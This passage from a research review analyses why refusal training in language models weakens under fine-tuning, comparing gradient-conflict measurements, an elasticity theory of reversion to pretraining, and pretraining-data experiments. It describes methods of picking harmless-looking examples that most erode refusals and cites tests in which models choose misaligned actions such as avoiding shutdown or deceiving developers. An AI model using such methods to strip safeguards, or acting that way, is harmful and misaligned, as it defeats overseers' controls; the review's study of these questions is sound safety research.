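If both gradients have a noise scale of 10,000 and each is estimated from 100 examples, a true cosine of −1 would appear as −0.01. Averaging the cosines from more batches of 100 wouldn't correct this, because noise shrinks each of them by the same factor.

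### The measurements side by side

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) makes the most direct comparison, between a task gradient and a refusal gradient, while varying the share of harmful examples in the task data. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) studies how the directions of safety and task gradients are related. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares gradients from two versions of a dataset of insecure code. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen et al., 2026) compares gradients from Dolly with the direction from a chat model's weights back to those of its pretrained version.

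| Study | Model | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B by default | Refusals and a task with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% harmful examples | Cosines of 0.02, −0.05, −0.09, −0.13 and −0.16 |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Safety-trained language models | Safety gradients and task gradients | Often negatively correlated |
| Giordani | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Insecure code and the same code with an educational purpose | Often at right angles or negative, after centring |
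| Bach and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly and the direction back to the pretrained weights | About 0.006 over all weights; −0.10 to 0.28 in selected last-layer weights |

### Harmless and harmful task data

In Yi and colleagues' default set-up, the harmless task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, and its gradient had a very small positive cosine with the refusal gradient. Even with entirely harmful data, which train the model to answer the kinds of request it should refuse, the cosine fell only to −0.16. Cosines over a whole network can evidently be small even when two datasets teach opposite behaviour.

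The average cosine also predicted the damage poorly. Interpolating between the measured values suggests a cosine of about 0.006 with 5% harmful examples and −0.008 with 10%. Yet after ordinary fine-tuning on such mixes, 34.9% and 51.0% of the model's replies to harmful prompts were unsafe, respectively. With 25% harmful examples, the cosine was −0.05, but the share of unsafe replies was only slightly higher, at 53.8%. A few examples that push hard against refusals can cause most of the damage but barely change the average when most examples don't push that way.

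The result for harmless data is evidence against a general conflict between refusing and learning a task. But labelling reviews is a narrow task with very short answers, and Seth and colleagues found that damage depends strongly on the subject of the data. Measuring the cosine the same way for Alpaca or Dolly would be more relevant to the 2023 results.

The timing of such measurements also matters, because fine-tuning can create conflict where none existed. Suppose the refusal gradient is zero at the start and the task gradient $g$ stays constant. After time $t$ the weights have moved by $-tg$, so the refusal gradient is now about $-tHg$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the refusal loss. Its product with the task gradient is

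$$-t\,g^\top H g$$

which is negative whenever the refusal loss curves upwards along $g$. A model with no balance at all will therefore show gradient conflict once fine-tuning has begun to damage its refusals. To test for a balance, researchers have to measure the cosine before the first step.

This also affects the choice of safety loss. The defence that Yi and colleagues built on their measurements uses the KL divergence from the original model. That divergence is at its minimum when fine-tuning starts, so its gradient is zero there, and a cosine calculated with it could measure only conflict that develops later.

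### Conflict in a few directions

Zhang, Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that safety and task gradients often conflict, meaning that they are negatively correlated. They report that safety gradients lie in a few directions, while task gradients spread over many more. This is compatible with Yi and colleagues' cosine of 0.02, because conflict confined to a few directions would barely affect a cosine over the whole network. *Safety at One Shot*, from largely the same group, describes the main safety directions as nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful data. That fits an overall cosine of −0.16 if the two gradients are nearly orthogonal in the remaining directions.

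Ponkshe and colleagues found that safe and useful directions overlap. This overlap is necessary for safety and task gradients to conflict, but it doesn't imply that they do. Two gradients that share a direction can push the same way along it on one dataset and opposite ways on another, so whether they are "often negatively correlated" may depend on the task.

Springer and colleagues assume that the fine-tuning gradient starts out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions. Conflict in a few directions would also differ from that assumption. A cosine near zero over all the weights is consistent with either, so to tell which is right, researchers would have to project the task gradient onto the sensitive directions and measure the projection's length.

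### Insecure code and the effect of centring

Giordani's experiment isolates the effect of a user's stated purpose. Two datasets contain identical answers with security flaws. In the first, the user says the code is for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. In the second, the user doesn't. Earlier work had found broad misalignment only after training on the second dataset. Giordani computed each example's gradient for the final attention projection, subtracted the mean, and compared the examples. Gradients were often similar within a dataset, but between datasets they were often at right angles or negatively correlated.

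Subtracting a common mean can produce this opposition by itself. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Centring removes everything the two datasets have in common, and the averages of two equally large groups are always exactly opposite afterward. The common part is still there in training, so a step on one dataset could help with both.

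The experiment shows that the model's gradient depends on the stated purpose of the code, even when the answer is the same. But Giordani didn't compute a refusal gradient, so the experiment doesn't show that the gradient from insecure code opposes it.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) took two models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, collected harmful replies from each, and measured how similar the gradients of code examples were to the gradients of those replies. A random insecure example had a higher similarity than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in Mistral Small 24B and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen coding model, where chance would give 50%. So insecure code and harmful behaviour are connected, but the strength of the connection varies a great deal between models.

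### Selected weights and the sign of the gradient

Bach and colleagues tried to avoid near-zero cosines by using only the 1,000 weights that the original post-training had changed most. In one matrix of the last layer of Qwen 2.5, this raised the average cosine for examples with large gradients from 0.029 to 0.119. In another last-layer matrix the average was 0.276, while in the middle layers it stayed close to zero. A relationship in the last layer would therefore barely show up in a cosine measured over the whole network.

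They interpret the positive values as a sign that fine-tuning reverses the original post-training. But training moves weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so if the gradient points towards the pretrained weights, the update moves away from them. Unless the calculation used the negative gradient, the Qwen result is evidence against reversion in those weights. In Llama 3.1, the sign depended on the matrix. The value was 0.104 in the last layer's MLP and −0.098 in its attention output.

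### Harmless examples that do unusual damage

Averages over a dataset can also hide differences between examples. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples most likely to weaken refusals. They computed an average gradient for harmful requests with harmful answers, $g_{\text{harm}}$, and another for safe answers, $g_{\text{safe}}$. They then gave each harmless example, with gradient $g$, the score

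$$g^\top g_{\text{harm}} - g^\top g_{\text{safe}}$$

and picked the 100 with the highest scores. As Reddy and colleagues describe the results, fine-tuning on these 100 raised the attack success rate to over 70%, against 13% for 100 random examples. This was comparable to the damage from 100 openly harmful examples. The selected examples contained nothing harmful, and many were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions.

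The subtraction makes this score more useful than a cosine with refusals alone. For the first token of a reply, the loss on "Sure" minus the loss on "Sorry" is

$$-\log p_{\text{Sure}} + \log p_{\text{Sorry}} = z_{\text{Sorry}} - z_{\text{Sure}}$$

because the softmax denominators cancel. If these are the top-scoring compliance and refusal tokens, the right-hand side is the refusal margin. The difference between the two gradients is therefore the gradient of the margin, and a positive score means that a small training step on the example lowers it. (He, Xia and Henderson averaged gradients over the first ten tokens, so in practice the match is only approximate.)

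*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computes the gradient of the margin, which is the score for "I" minus the score for "Sure" at the start of a reply to a harmful prompt, and multiplies it by the gradient of each fine-tuning example. This still works in a saturated model. In the one-parameter model, the gradient of the refusal loss shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1, but the gradient of the margin is always 1.

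For the same reason, we can't use either score to detect a hidden balance. An example can lower the margin whether or not opposing data was keeping the margin stable.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found that 100 examples from harmless datasets could seriously weaken refusals. *GradShield* describes their method as a search for outliers in the data. An outlier may damage refusals just because it produces a large update, even if it doesn't conflict with them in particular.

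Bach and colleagues' results support that possibility. They ranked Dolly examples only by the length of their gradients, without any safety data, and trained on 3,000 at a time:

| Training examples | Qwen 2.5 7B, attack success | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those with medium gradients. Bach and colleagues think these short answers conflict with the long replies the model would normally give. This conflict is about format, and it may weaken refusals only because they share weights with the model's usual style.

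In a longer series of fine-tuning tasks, limiting the length of each batch's gradient lowered attack success in Qwen from 36.7% to 31.2%, while selecting examples with medium gradients lowered it to 10.2%. The researchers conclude that the damage comes from particular examples and not just from the size of the update. But shortening a batch's average gradient leaves its direction unchanged, so the examples with the largest gradients still dominate it. Rescaling each example's gradient before averaging would be a better test.

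The examples that weaken refusals also share no obvious feature. Lists and mathematics stood out in one study, very short answers in another, and open-ended questions with long answers in the earlier *DataShield* study.

### Training on the least conflicting examples

If conflict with refusals is necessary for the damage, harmless examples without it should be safe to train on. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples for conflict and training on the lowest 100. For one ranking, they adapted He, Xia and Henderson's method, using the cosine between each example's gradient and the gradient of openly harmful data. For the other, they used Guan and colleagues' selection method. They trained all the weights of the same three versions of Llama 3.1 8B as in their main experiments:

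| Version before fine-tuning | Before | 100 random examples | Least conflicting, He ranking | Least conflicting, Guan ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Under the He ranking, avoiding conflict always helped. It removed about a third of the rise in attack success in the first two versions and about a seventh in the third. But more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. (They also call the damage from low-conflict and random examples "comparable", which understates a gap of 29 points in the second version.)

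Under the Guan ranking, the version with 10,000 extra safety examples did worse on the supposedly least conflicting examples than on random ones, 70.6% against 63.4%. Some of this could be chance, since 100 Alpaca examples brought the same version to 59.6% in Guo and colleagues' main experiment. A search for outliers may also not rank examples by conflict very well.

The test can't completely rule out that conflict is necessary. The 100 lowest-ranked examples conflict less than the rest of Alpaca, but they may still conflict somewhat. The ranking also measures similarity to harmful answers rather than opposition to refusals, and the gradients may change during the 25 training steps. A stricter test would check that the examples don't lower the refusal margin at the start, then recompute their gradients during training.

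Harsher training in Guo and colleagues' experiments probably explains much of the difference between their results and He, Xia and Henderson's. In He, Xia and Henderson's 2024 study, random examples raised attack success to only 13%, so the choice of examples mattered a great deal. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, random examples raised it to between 63% and 83%, and the training also damaged the released Llama's general knowledge. When training does that much general damage, even well-chosen examples can't protect refusals. Under gentler training, conflict between safety and task gradients may account for a larger share of the remaining loss of refusals.

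### Measuring opposition in the original training data

These results show that some fine-tuning data oppose refusals, most clearly when the data are harmful, and that refusals can also collapse after training on examples chosen to avoid conflict. They don't show that opposing data kept the refusals stable before fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues found that judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, but their evidence came from preference models trained mainly on one kind of judgement.

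Reddy and colleagues used data closer to the original training data. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an open post-training dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe replies. They then removed the top 20% and trained three small models on the rest. This lowered the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of text to each harmful request, from 47.7% to 37% in Qwen 3 1.7B, from 38% to 30% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 48% to 41% in Olmo 2 1B. Removing the 20% that an automated judge considered least safe made little difference, so the gradients reflected something that wasn't visible in the text.

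An ordinary post-training mix can therefore contain many examples that make a model easier to attack. But Reddy and colleagues computed the scores in a separate model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and measured similarity to unsafe replies instead of opposition to refusals. They didn't measure whether gradients from different parts of Tulu 3 cancelled in the models they trained on it.

Someone with the same data and a model trained on it could do this. They would divide the mix into refusals, harmless requests that look alarming, and everything else, then compute each part's average gradient $g_k$ at the final checkpoint. If $w_k$ is each part's share of the training examples, a version of Mircea and colleagues' measure gives the degree of cancellation:

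$$C = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_k w_k g_k\right|}{\sum_k w_k |g_k|}$$

$C$ is 1 for a perfect balance and 0 if all the gradients agree. In a saturated model, all the gradients are tiny and $C$ could take almost any value, so the lengths $|g_k|$ matter as much as $C$. Comparing these lengths with their values early in post-training would show whether they had shrunk. To keep noise from inflating the lengths, the researchers could split each part into two random halves and take the dot product of the halves' gradients. On average, this equals the squared length of the true gradient, because the noise in the two halves is independent.

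All the sources have to come from the same training stage, and their gradients have to be computed with the loss used at that stage. The computation should be manageable for small models. Reddy and colleagues processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 chips, although they used only the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and compressed the gradients.

The researchers could then test whether the balance matters by training one copy of the model further on the full mix and another on the same mix without its refusals, using identical settings and adding no new data. If opposing data had held the refusals in place, the refusal margin should start to fall at once in the second copy but not in the first. If the model was saturated instead, the remaining data would have almost no effect on refusals, and both copies should keep refusing at about the same rate.

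## Do models return to pretraining, or to wherever they were before?

If pretraining supplies one side of a balance, as the elasticity theory holds, a model should move back towards its pretrained behaviour more easily than away from it. It should tend towards that same behaviour whatever training came in between. Changing the pretraining data should also change how far or how fast the model reverts.

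A fast return is weak evidence of a pull toward pretraining. In the one-parameter model, saturated refusals were much faster to reverse than to build, even though the example involved no pretraining data. A convincing experiment therefore has to compare the return with an equally large move in the other direction, or change the pretraining.

### The alignment score and two forces

Huang and colleagues derive the rebound force from a formula for how a training step changes an alignment score. They define the score as the probability that the model's reply to a test prompt falls in an "aligned" set, such as the replies a judge rates as safe. For safety, it is roughly one minus the attack success rate.

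Take replies of a single token, and let $p$ be the alignment score. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes it by approximately

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\,(q^+ - q^-)^\top K\,(d - \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's current distribution over tokens and $d$ is the distribution in the fine-tuning data. $q^+$ is the model's distribution over tokens when its reply is aligned, and $q^-$ is its distribution when the reply isn't. The matrix $K$, called the kernel, measures how much a training update to one token's score changes the scores of other tokens.

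The factor $p(1-p)$ converts small changes in scores into changes in probability. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the same small change in scores has much less effect on a model that is almost certain to refuse than on one that refuses half the time.

Huang and colleagues split the rest of the formula in two:

$$F_{\text{drive}} = (q^+ - q^-)^\top K d, \qquad F_{\text{rebound}} = -(q^+ - q^-)^\top K \pi$$

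The driving force depends on the new data, and the rebound force depends on the model's current outputs. For longer replies, the analysis sums the forces over all positions, weighting each position by the probability that the model reaches it by that route. It also assumes that the relative structure of $K$ stays about the same during fine-tuning.

The formula for the rebound force contains no record of an earlier state, although the word "rebound" suggests one. Ordinary training raises the scores of the tokens in the data and lowers the scores of the tokens that the model currently favours. The rebound force is the part that lowers scores. It acts only during training, and the driving force cancels it exactly if the data match the model's own outputs.

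### A worked example

The simplest case is the identity kernel, $K = I$, where a push on one token's score changes that score alone. The rebound force becomes

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -p\sum_i (q_i^+)^2 + (1-p)\sum_j (q_j^-)^2$$

Each sum of squares measures narrowness. It is 1 if the model always uses the same token and 0.25 if it uses four tokens equally often.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.9. When it complies, it starts with one of four equally likely words, including "Sure". The table compares a version whose refusals all start with "Sorry" and a version whose refusals start with one of four equally likely words. The learning rate is 0.1.

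| | One refusal word | Four refusal words |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound force | −0.875 | −0.200 |
| Change in $p$ if every new answer opens with a word the model almost never uses | −0.0079 | −0.0018 |
| Change in $p$ if every new answer opens with "Sure" | −0.0101 | −0.0041 |
| Change in $p$ if the data match the model's own outputs | 0 | 0 |

In the first kind of fine-tuning, the driving force is close to zero, yet refusals still weaken. They weaken more than four times as fast in the version with one refusal word because all of its refusals depend on a single score, which each step lowers by a large amount. The other version spreads the same loss over four scores.

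With no driving force, the rebound force vanishes when

$$p = \frac{\sum_j (q_j^-)^2}{\sum_i (q_i^+)^2 + \sum_j (q_j^-)^2}$$

This is 0.5 for the model with four refusal words and 0.2 for the model with one. Neither number depends on pretraining. If the pretrained model had refused this prompt 5% of the time and a later version with four refusal words refused it 10% of the time, the rebound force would push the refusal rate up, away from the pretrained rate. In a real network, pretraining could matter through $K$ and the words the model tends to use, but the formula doesn't require the model to move back towards its pretrained behaviour.

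Huang and colleagues conclude that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are both easier to reverse. This is right for the force on the scores, but $p(1-p)$ shrinks as that force grows. When refusals and compliant answers are equally varied, the alignment score falls fastest at about $p = 0.79$ and only a tenth as fast at $p = 0.99$.

### Reversing safe and misaligned models

To test these ideas, Huang and colleagues started from pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, which they first trained on Alpaca so that the models could follow instructions. They then taught each model a behaviour and afterwards trained it on the opposite one, with 8,192 examples for each stage. In the safety experiment, safe replies came first and unsafe replies from BeaverTails second. In the misalignment experiment, harmful advice came first and correct advice second. (They left Qwen3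 out of the safety experiment because its pretrained release already included some safety training.)

In both experiments, the second stage quickly took the models back to their starting level, no matter how long the first stage lasted. A few training steps on correct advice removed most of the misaligned behaviour. The same happened with film reviews, whether the models learned to write favourable or unfavourable ones first.

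These results are evidence against the idea that something specific to safety training makes it fragile, but they don't settle whether pretraining pulls models back. The starting level lay between those of the safe and the misaligned models, so a pull towards that level would explain why both moved back. But the second-stage data also trained both models to move in those directions, which could explain the results without a pull. Researchers could test this by training the starting model on the same unsafe replies and checking whether it moves away from its starting level more slowly than the safety-trained model moves back towards it.

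The length of safety training is more informative. Ji and colleagues found that models with more safety training fell faster and ended up worse, whereas Huang and colleagues found a rapid return however long the training lasted. The one-parameter model, where extra safety training barely lengthens a reversal, fits Huang and colleagues' newer result better.

### Narrow refusals

The theory's most specific prediction is that narrow safety data should make refusals easier to undo. To test this, Huang and colleagues put together four sets of safe replies to the same harmful requests. The narrowest set used one fixed refusal sentence, and the next used ten. The third used replies written by Qwen3 8B, and the broadest contained those replies rewritten in ten styles, from poetic to technical.

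Models trained on narrower sets started with lower safety scores. When Huang and colleagues compared models with the same score, those trained on narrower sets also lost their safety faster, whether they were fine-tuned on unsafe answers or on Alpaca.

The theory predicts this pattern, but so do other explanations. A fixed sentence is much shorter than a full reply from Qwen3, so the model trains on fewer tokens, and the thin-layer view also predicts that refusals of that kind would be fragile. The models were tested on the same requests they had trained on, so the results may not hold for new ones.

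The Alpaca result is further complicated because Huang and colleagues had already used Alpaca to prepare the models before safety training. They chose it for the later fine-tuning because it has little to do with safety, which should leave the rebound force to act almost alone. But fine-tuning on it again returned the models to data from the stage just before safety training, so the driving force may not have been small. A dataset the models had never seen would better test whether they go back to pretraining or to that intermediate stage.

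None of these experiments measured the two forces. The kernel and the distributions over whole replies are too large to compute for a language model, and Huang and colleagues describe their results as evidence of consistency with the theory. Their learning rate was also low. In the BeaverTails experiment it was $5\times10^{-7}$, a fortieth of the rate that Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2, so $K$ may change more under ordinary settings.

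### What earlier training leaves behind

A model can return to its old refusal rate and still differ from the model it was before. Huang and colleagues showed this by adding a third training stage. They stopped the second stage when the alignment score was back at its starting level, to within half a percentage point for safety, and then trained the model on the first stage's data again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. They found this effect, which they call rehearsal priming, for safety, misalignment and both kinds of film review.

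The theory explains this through $q^+$. For example, a model might refuse a prompt 10% of the time, splitting its refusals equally among four words and its compliant responses equally among four others. Training it on safety data in which every response is a refusal using "Sorry" gives a driving force of 0.25 and a rebound force of 0.2, or 0.45 in total. If earlier training has left the model with the same refusal rate but "Sorry" as its only refusal word, the driving force is 1 and the rebound force is 0.125, or 1.125 in total, so refusals return 2.5 times as fast.

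Huang and colleagues also measured the probability Gemma 2 2B assigned to the safe replies from the first stage once its behaviour had returned to the starting level. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for the base model, −1.152 when the first stage had lasted 128 steps and −1.041 when it had lasted 1,024. A typical token's probability therefore rose from about 25% to 32% and then 35%. The other two runs gave nearly the same figures. The rise was less regular for misalignment.

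The comparison with the base model overstates the lasting effect of the first stage, because the base model didn't go through the second stage either. Training on unsafe answers to the same kind of prompt could by itself make other answers to such prompts more predictable. But that doesn't easily explain why the probability kept rising with the length of the first stage. Neither does a pull towards pretraining, which would tend to erase differences caused by the first stage's length.

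Models with longer earlier training recovered faster from the same score, so at least part of the speed comes from what that training left in the network. This helps explain the fast recovery that Guo and colleagues achieved with ten safety examples, which could otherwise have meant only that refusing is easy to learn.

### Misaligning and realigning chat models

Developers want to know whether safety training is easier to break than to repair. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six fine-tuning methods for both. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on up to 390 harmful questions with unsafe answers, then tried to repair Llama and Gemma with examples from two public preference datasets.

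Fine-tuning with LoRA on only 13 examples made every model except Gemma much less safe. Gemma resisted every method except odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains a model to imitate the preferred answer and to favour it over the rejected one. ORPO was the most effective method overall for misaligning models. DPO was the best for realigning them, though it somewhat reduced their general ability.

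This asymmetry is between methods, although the paper describes it as one between attack and defence. It doesn't show that models move more readily towards unsafe behaviour, because misaligning and realigning used different data. The misaligning examples contrasted an explicit unsafe answer with a stock refusal. In the realigning examples, the preferred answer only had to be less harmful than the other one, and the two answers often differed in less regular ways. A pull from pretraining could have been present or absent in either case.

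Some attempts at repair made models less safe, as when Zhang and colleagues used LoRA or ORPO on copies of Gemma that earlier attacks had failed to misalign. This conflicts with a simple balance view, which predicts that more safety data will strengthen refusals. A likely explanation is that Gemma already refused firmly, and the new data taught it to imitate answers that were the better of two but weaker than its own.

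Their repeated attacks and repairs of Llama are more relevant to the effect of earlier training. Over five rounds with ORPO, the model tended to be safer after each attack than after the previous attack, and less safe after each repair than after the previous repair. Its general ability also declined modestly. The scores seemed to level off with two other repair datasets, one of which was built from the same questions as the attack.

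Attacks and repairs both weakened over successive rounds. If pretraining pulled strongly towards unsafe behaviour, we would expect only the repairs to weaken. This result can be consistent with rehearsal priming because Huang and colleagues measured how fast a model relearns, while Zhang and colleagues measured where it ended up after each round. A model could start to relearn quickly and still stop short of its earlier level.

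### Removing knowledge from pretraining

A more direct way to test for a pull from pretraining is to change the pretraining data and train a model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter for text related to biological threats. The stronger version of the filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

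The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did about as well on other tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times the training that earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

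This is some of the strongest evidence that a safeguard can survive fine-tuning, though it isn't evidence about a balance between opposing gradients. Wikipedia text can weaken a safeguard that hides knowledge, because the knowledge is still in the network, but it can't supply facts that the network never learned and the text doesn't contain. O'Brien and colleagues also hadn't taught these models to refuse, so there was no refusal for pretraining to counteract.

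The filtered models still did well on questions about hazardous information when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt. So the filter removed facts but not the tendency to answer. A model like this could agree to a harmful request and then give a useless reply, which some judges would count as a successful attack and others wouldn't.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. They found that filtered models from an earlier project, *Safety Pretraining* (2025), did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. This makes sense if a model learns to comply from nearly all text in which someone answers a question, because a filter for harmful text would leave most of that text in place.

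### Adding examples of good behaviour

Developers can add text that shows the behaviour they want instead of removing harmful text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text without most discussion of AI. The other two were also trained on synthetic documents, about 1% of their data, about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI chose a misaligned action in one version's documents and an aligned action in the other's.

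The test gave each model a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not those drawn from a textbook. The table shows how often each pretrained model chose the misaligned action:

| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from a textbook |
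|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples thus worked much better than removing bad ones. All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included about 150,000 safety examples, and the same DPO. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. So the pretraining data still affect the model after this training, as the balance view requires.

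Other results fit that view less well. After the same later training, a model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than one trained on ordinary web text. If pretraining data pulled a model towards the behaviour it describes, the first model should have been more misaligned.

The amount of data also mattered less than the elasticity theory's size-weighted balance would imply. When Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents throughout pretraining, the finished model was misaligned 13.2% of the time. When they added only 0.5 billion tokens, one-eleventh as many, at the end of pretraining, the figure was 15.2%. Coming last probably made up for the smaller number of documents, which suggests that the order of training matters as much as the quantity of data.

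### Does the effect survive further training?

Tice and colleagues tested directly for a return to pretraining by fine-tuning the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed close to where they had been before this training and did not return to their levels at the end of pretraining, so they found no sign of elasticity in this setting.

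This is useful evidence against a pull that acts regardless of the new data, but weaker evidence that the models would be stable under other fine-tuning, because the data were familiar. The multiple-choice questions had appeared in two earlier stages, and the code came from the same family of datasets as the models' supervised training. If the models already fitted most of these data, the gradients would have been small and little would have changed anyway. The test also measured a choice between two actions, which may respond to fine-tuning differently from refusals.

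Tice and colleagues got a very different result when they fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned. Good examples in pretraining had changed how the models behaved before fine-tuning, but none of the four kinds of pretraining consistently reduced the misalignment.

Three other projects looked at safety on harmful requests:

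- *Safety Pretraining* compared models that had met safety data during pretraining with models that had only later safety training. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the attack success rate rose only slightly in the first group and much more in the second.
- *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied the point at which safety data first appeared. With ordinary decoding, refusals survived mathematical fine-tuning best when the safety data began after roughly 20% or 60% of pretraining. With a decoding method that searches for safer continuations, it was best to begin at the start.
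- *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) taught models during pretraining to reflect on safety. After benign fine-tuning their attack success rate was near zero, and it stayed low after harmful fine-tuning, which raised the rate above 75% both in an ordinary model and in SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*.

The test partly protected the reflective model, which may explain why the last result seems to contradict the failure that Tice and colleagues found with harmful advice. Fine-tuning used a standard prompt format, but the test added a marker that starts a safety reflection. The harmful examples had never included that marker, so they may have changed the model's ordinary replies while leaving the reflective ones mostly alone. Every model's new data also included about 30 examples from its earlier supervised training. SafeLM still failed with this addition, so these examples alone don't explain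 the difference.

### A weaker pull or a larger margin

Safety data in pretraining can evidently help refusals survive benign fine-tuning. On the balance view, this happens because pretraining pulls less strongly towards compliance. An equally plausible explanation is that these models start with a larger refusal margin and lose it at the same rate as other models.

Suppose two models refuse every harmful prompt when they always pick the most likely token, but one has a refusal margin of 2.2 and the other has a margin of 5. If fine-tuning lowers both margins by 0.1 per step, the first model starts to comply after 22 steps and the second after 50. After 30 steps, the second looks far more robust, even though the pull on both is the same. *Safety Pretraining* reports that all its models had low attack success rates before fine-tuning, but a model with either margin could have a low rate.

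Separating the two explanations would require pretraining models on different data, giving them the same later training, and recording the refusal margin at every step of identical benign fine-tuning. A larger starting margin would produce a higher line with the same slope. If the pretraining data had changed the pull itself, the slopes would differ from the first few steps, even between models with the same starting margin.

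## Does behaviour tip suddenly while the inside drifts?

Fine-tuning can shrink a refusal margin a little at every step without changing any reply until the margin reaches zero. A developer who only reads the replies would see a safe model suddenly become unsafe. This description combines three claims: the model's internal state changes smoothly, its visible behaviour changes at a threshold, and the internal change gives warning. Each can be true without the others. For example, smooth drift may be too fast for anyone to catch, and behaviour may change suddenly because the internal state did.

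### How a smooth decline can look sudden

Suppose a model's refusal margins on a set of harmful prompts average 5, and fine-tuning lowers them all by 0.1 per step. If the model always picks the likeliest first token, it refuses each prompt until that prompt's margin falls below zero. The refusal rate at each step therefore depends on how much the margins differ between prompts. In the table, the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 for similar prompts and 2 for varied ones. In the last column, the model instead samples its first token from its probabilities.

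| Step | Average margin | Similar prompts, likeliest token | Varied prompts, likeliest token | Similar prompts, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 20 | 3 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| 30 | 2 | 100% | 84% | 87% |
| 40 | 1 | 98% | 69% | 72% |
| 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | −1 | 2% | 31% | 28% |

When the test prompts are similar and the model always picks the most likely token, refusals collapse between steps 40 and 60, although the margin falls no faster than before. With varied prompts or random sampling, the same decline in the margin makes refusals fall gradually. A sudden collapse can therefore come from using similar prompts and always picking the most likely token, with no instability in the model. Sampling several replies to each prompt would reveal the decline by step 30.

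### What a real tipping point would look like

At a real tipping point, the margin itself jumps. Suppose the margin $x$ rests at a minimum of the loss

$$L(x) = \frac{x^4}{4} - \frac{x^2}{2} - rx$$

where $r$ is the data's net push towards refusing. When $r$ is zero, the loss has two valleys, one at $x = 1$ (refusing) and one at $x = -1$ (complying). As $r$ falls to −0.38, the refusing valley moves only to $x = 0.63$. Just below $r = -0.385$ it disappears, and the margin slides to about −1.15. Returning $r$ to −0.38 doesn't bring the refusals back. The model keeps complying until $r$ rises above 0.385.

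A small change in $r$ moves the resting margin by $1/(3x^2-1)$ times as much. This sensitivity rises sharply before the jump, from 0.5 at $r = 0$ to 1.2 at $r = -0.3$ and 5.3 at $r = -0.38$.

The one-parameter model from earlier can't tip like this, even when its gradients are balanced, because its loss has only one minimum. To show a tipping point, researchers would need to find a jump in the margin, a failure to recover when they undo the change in the data, or a sharp rise in sensitivity.

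### Emergent misalignment

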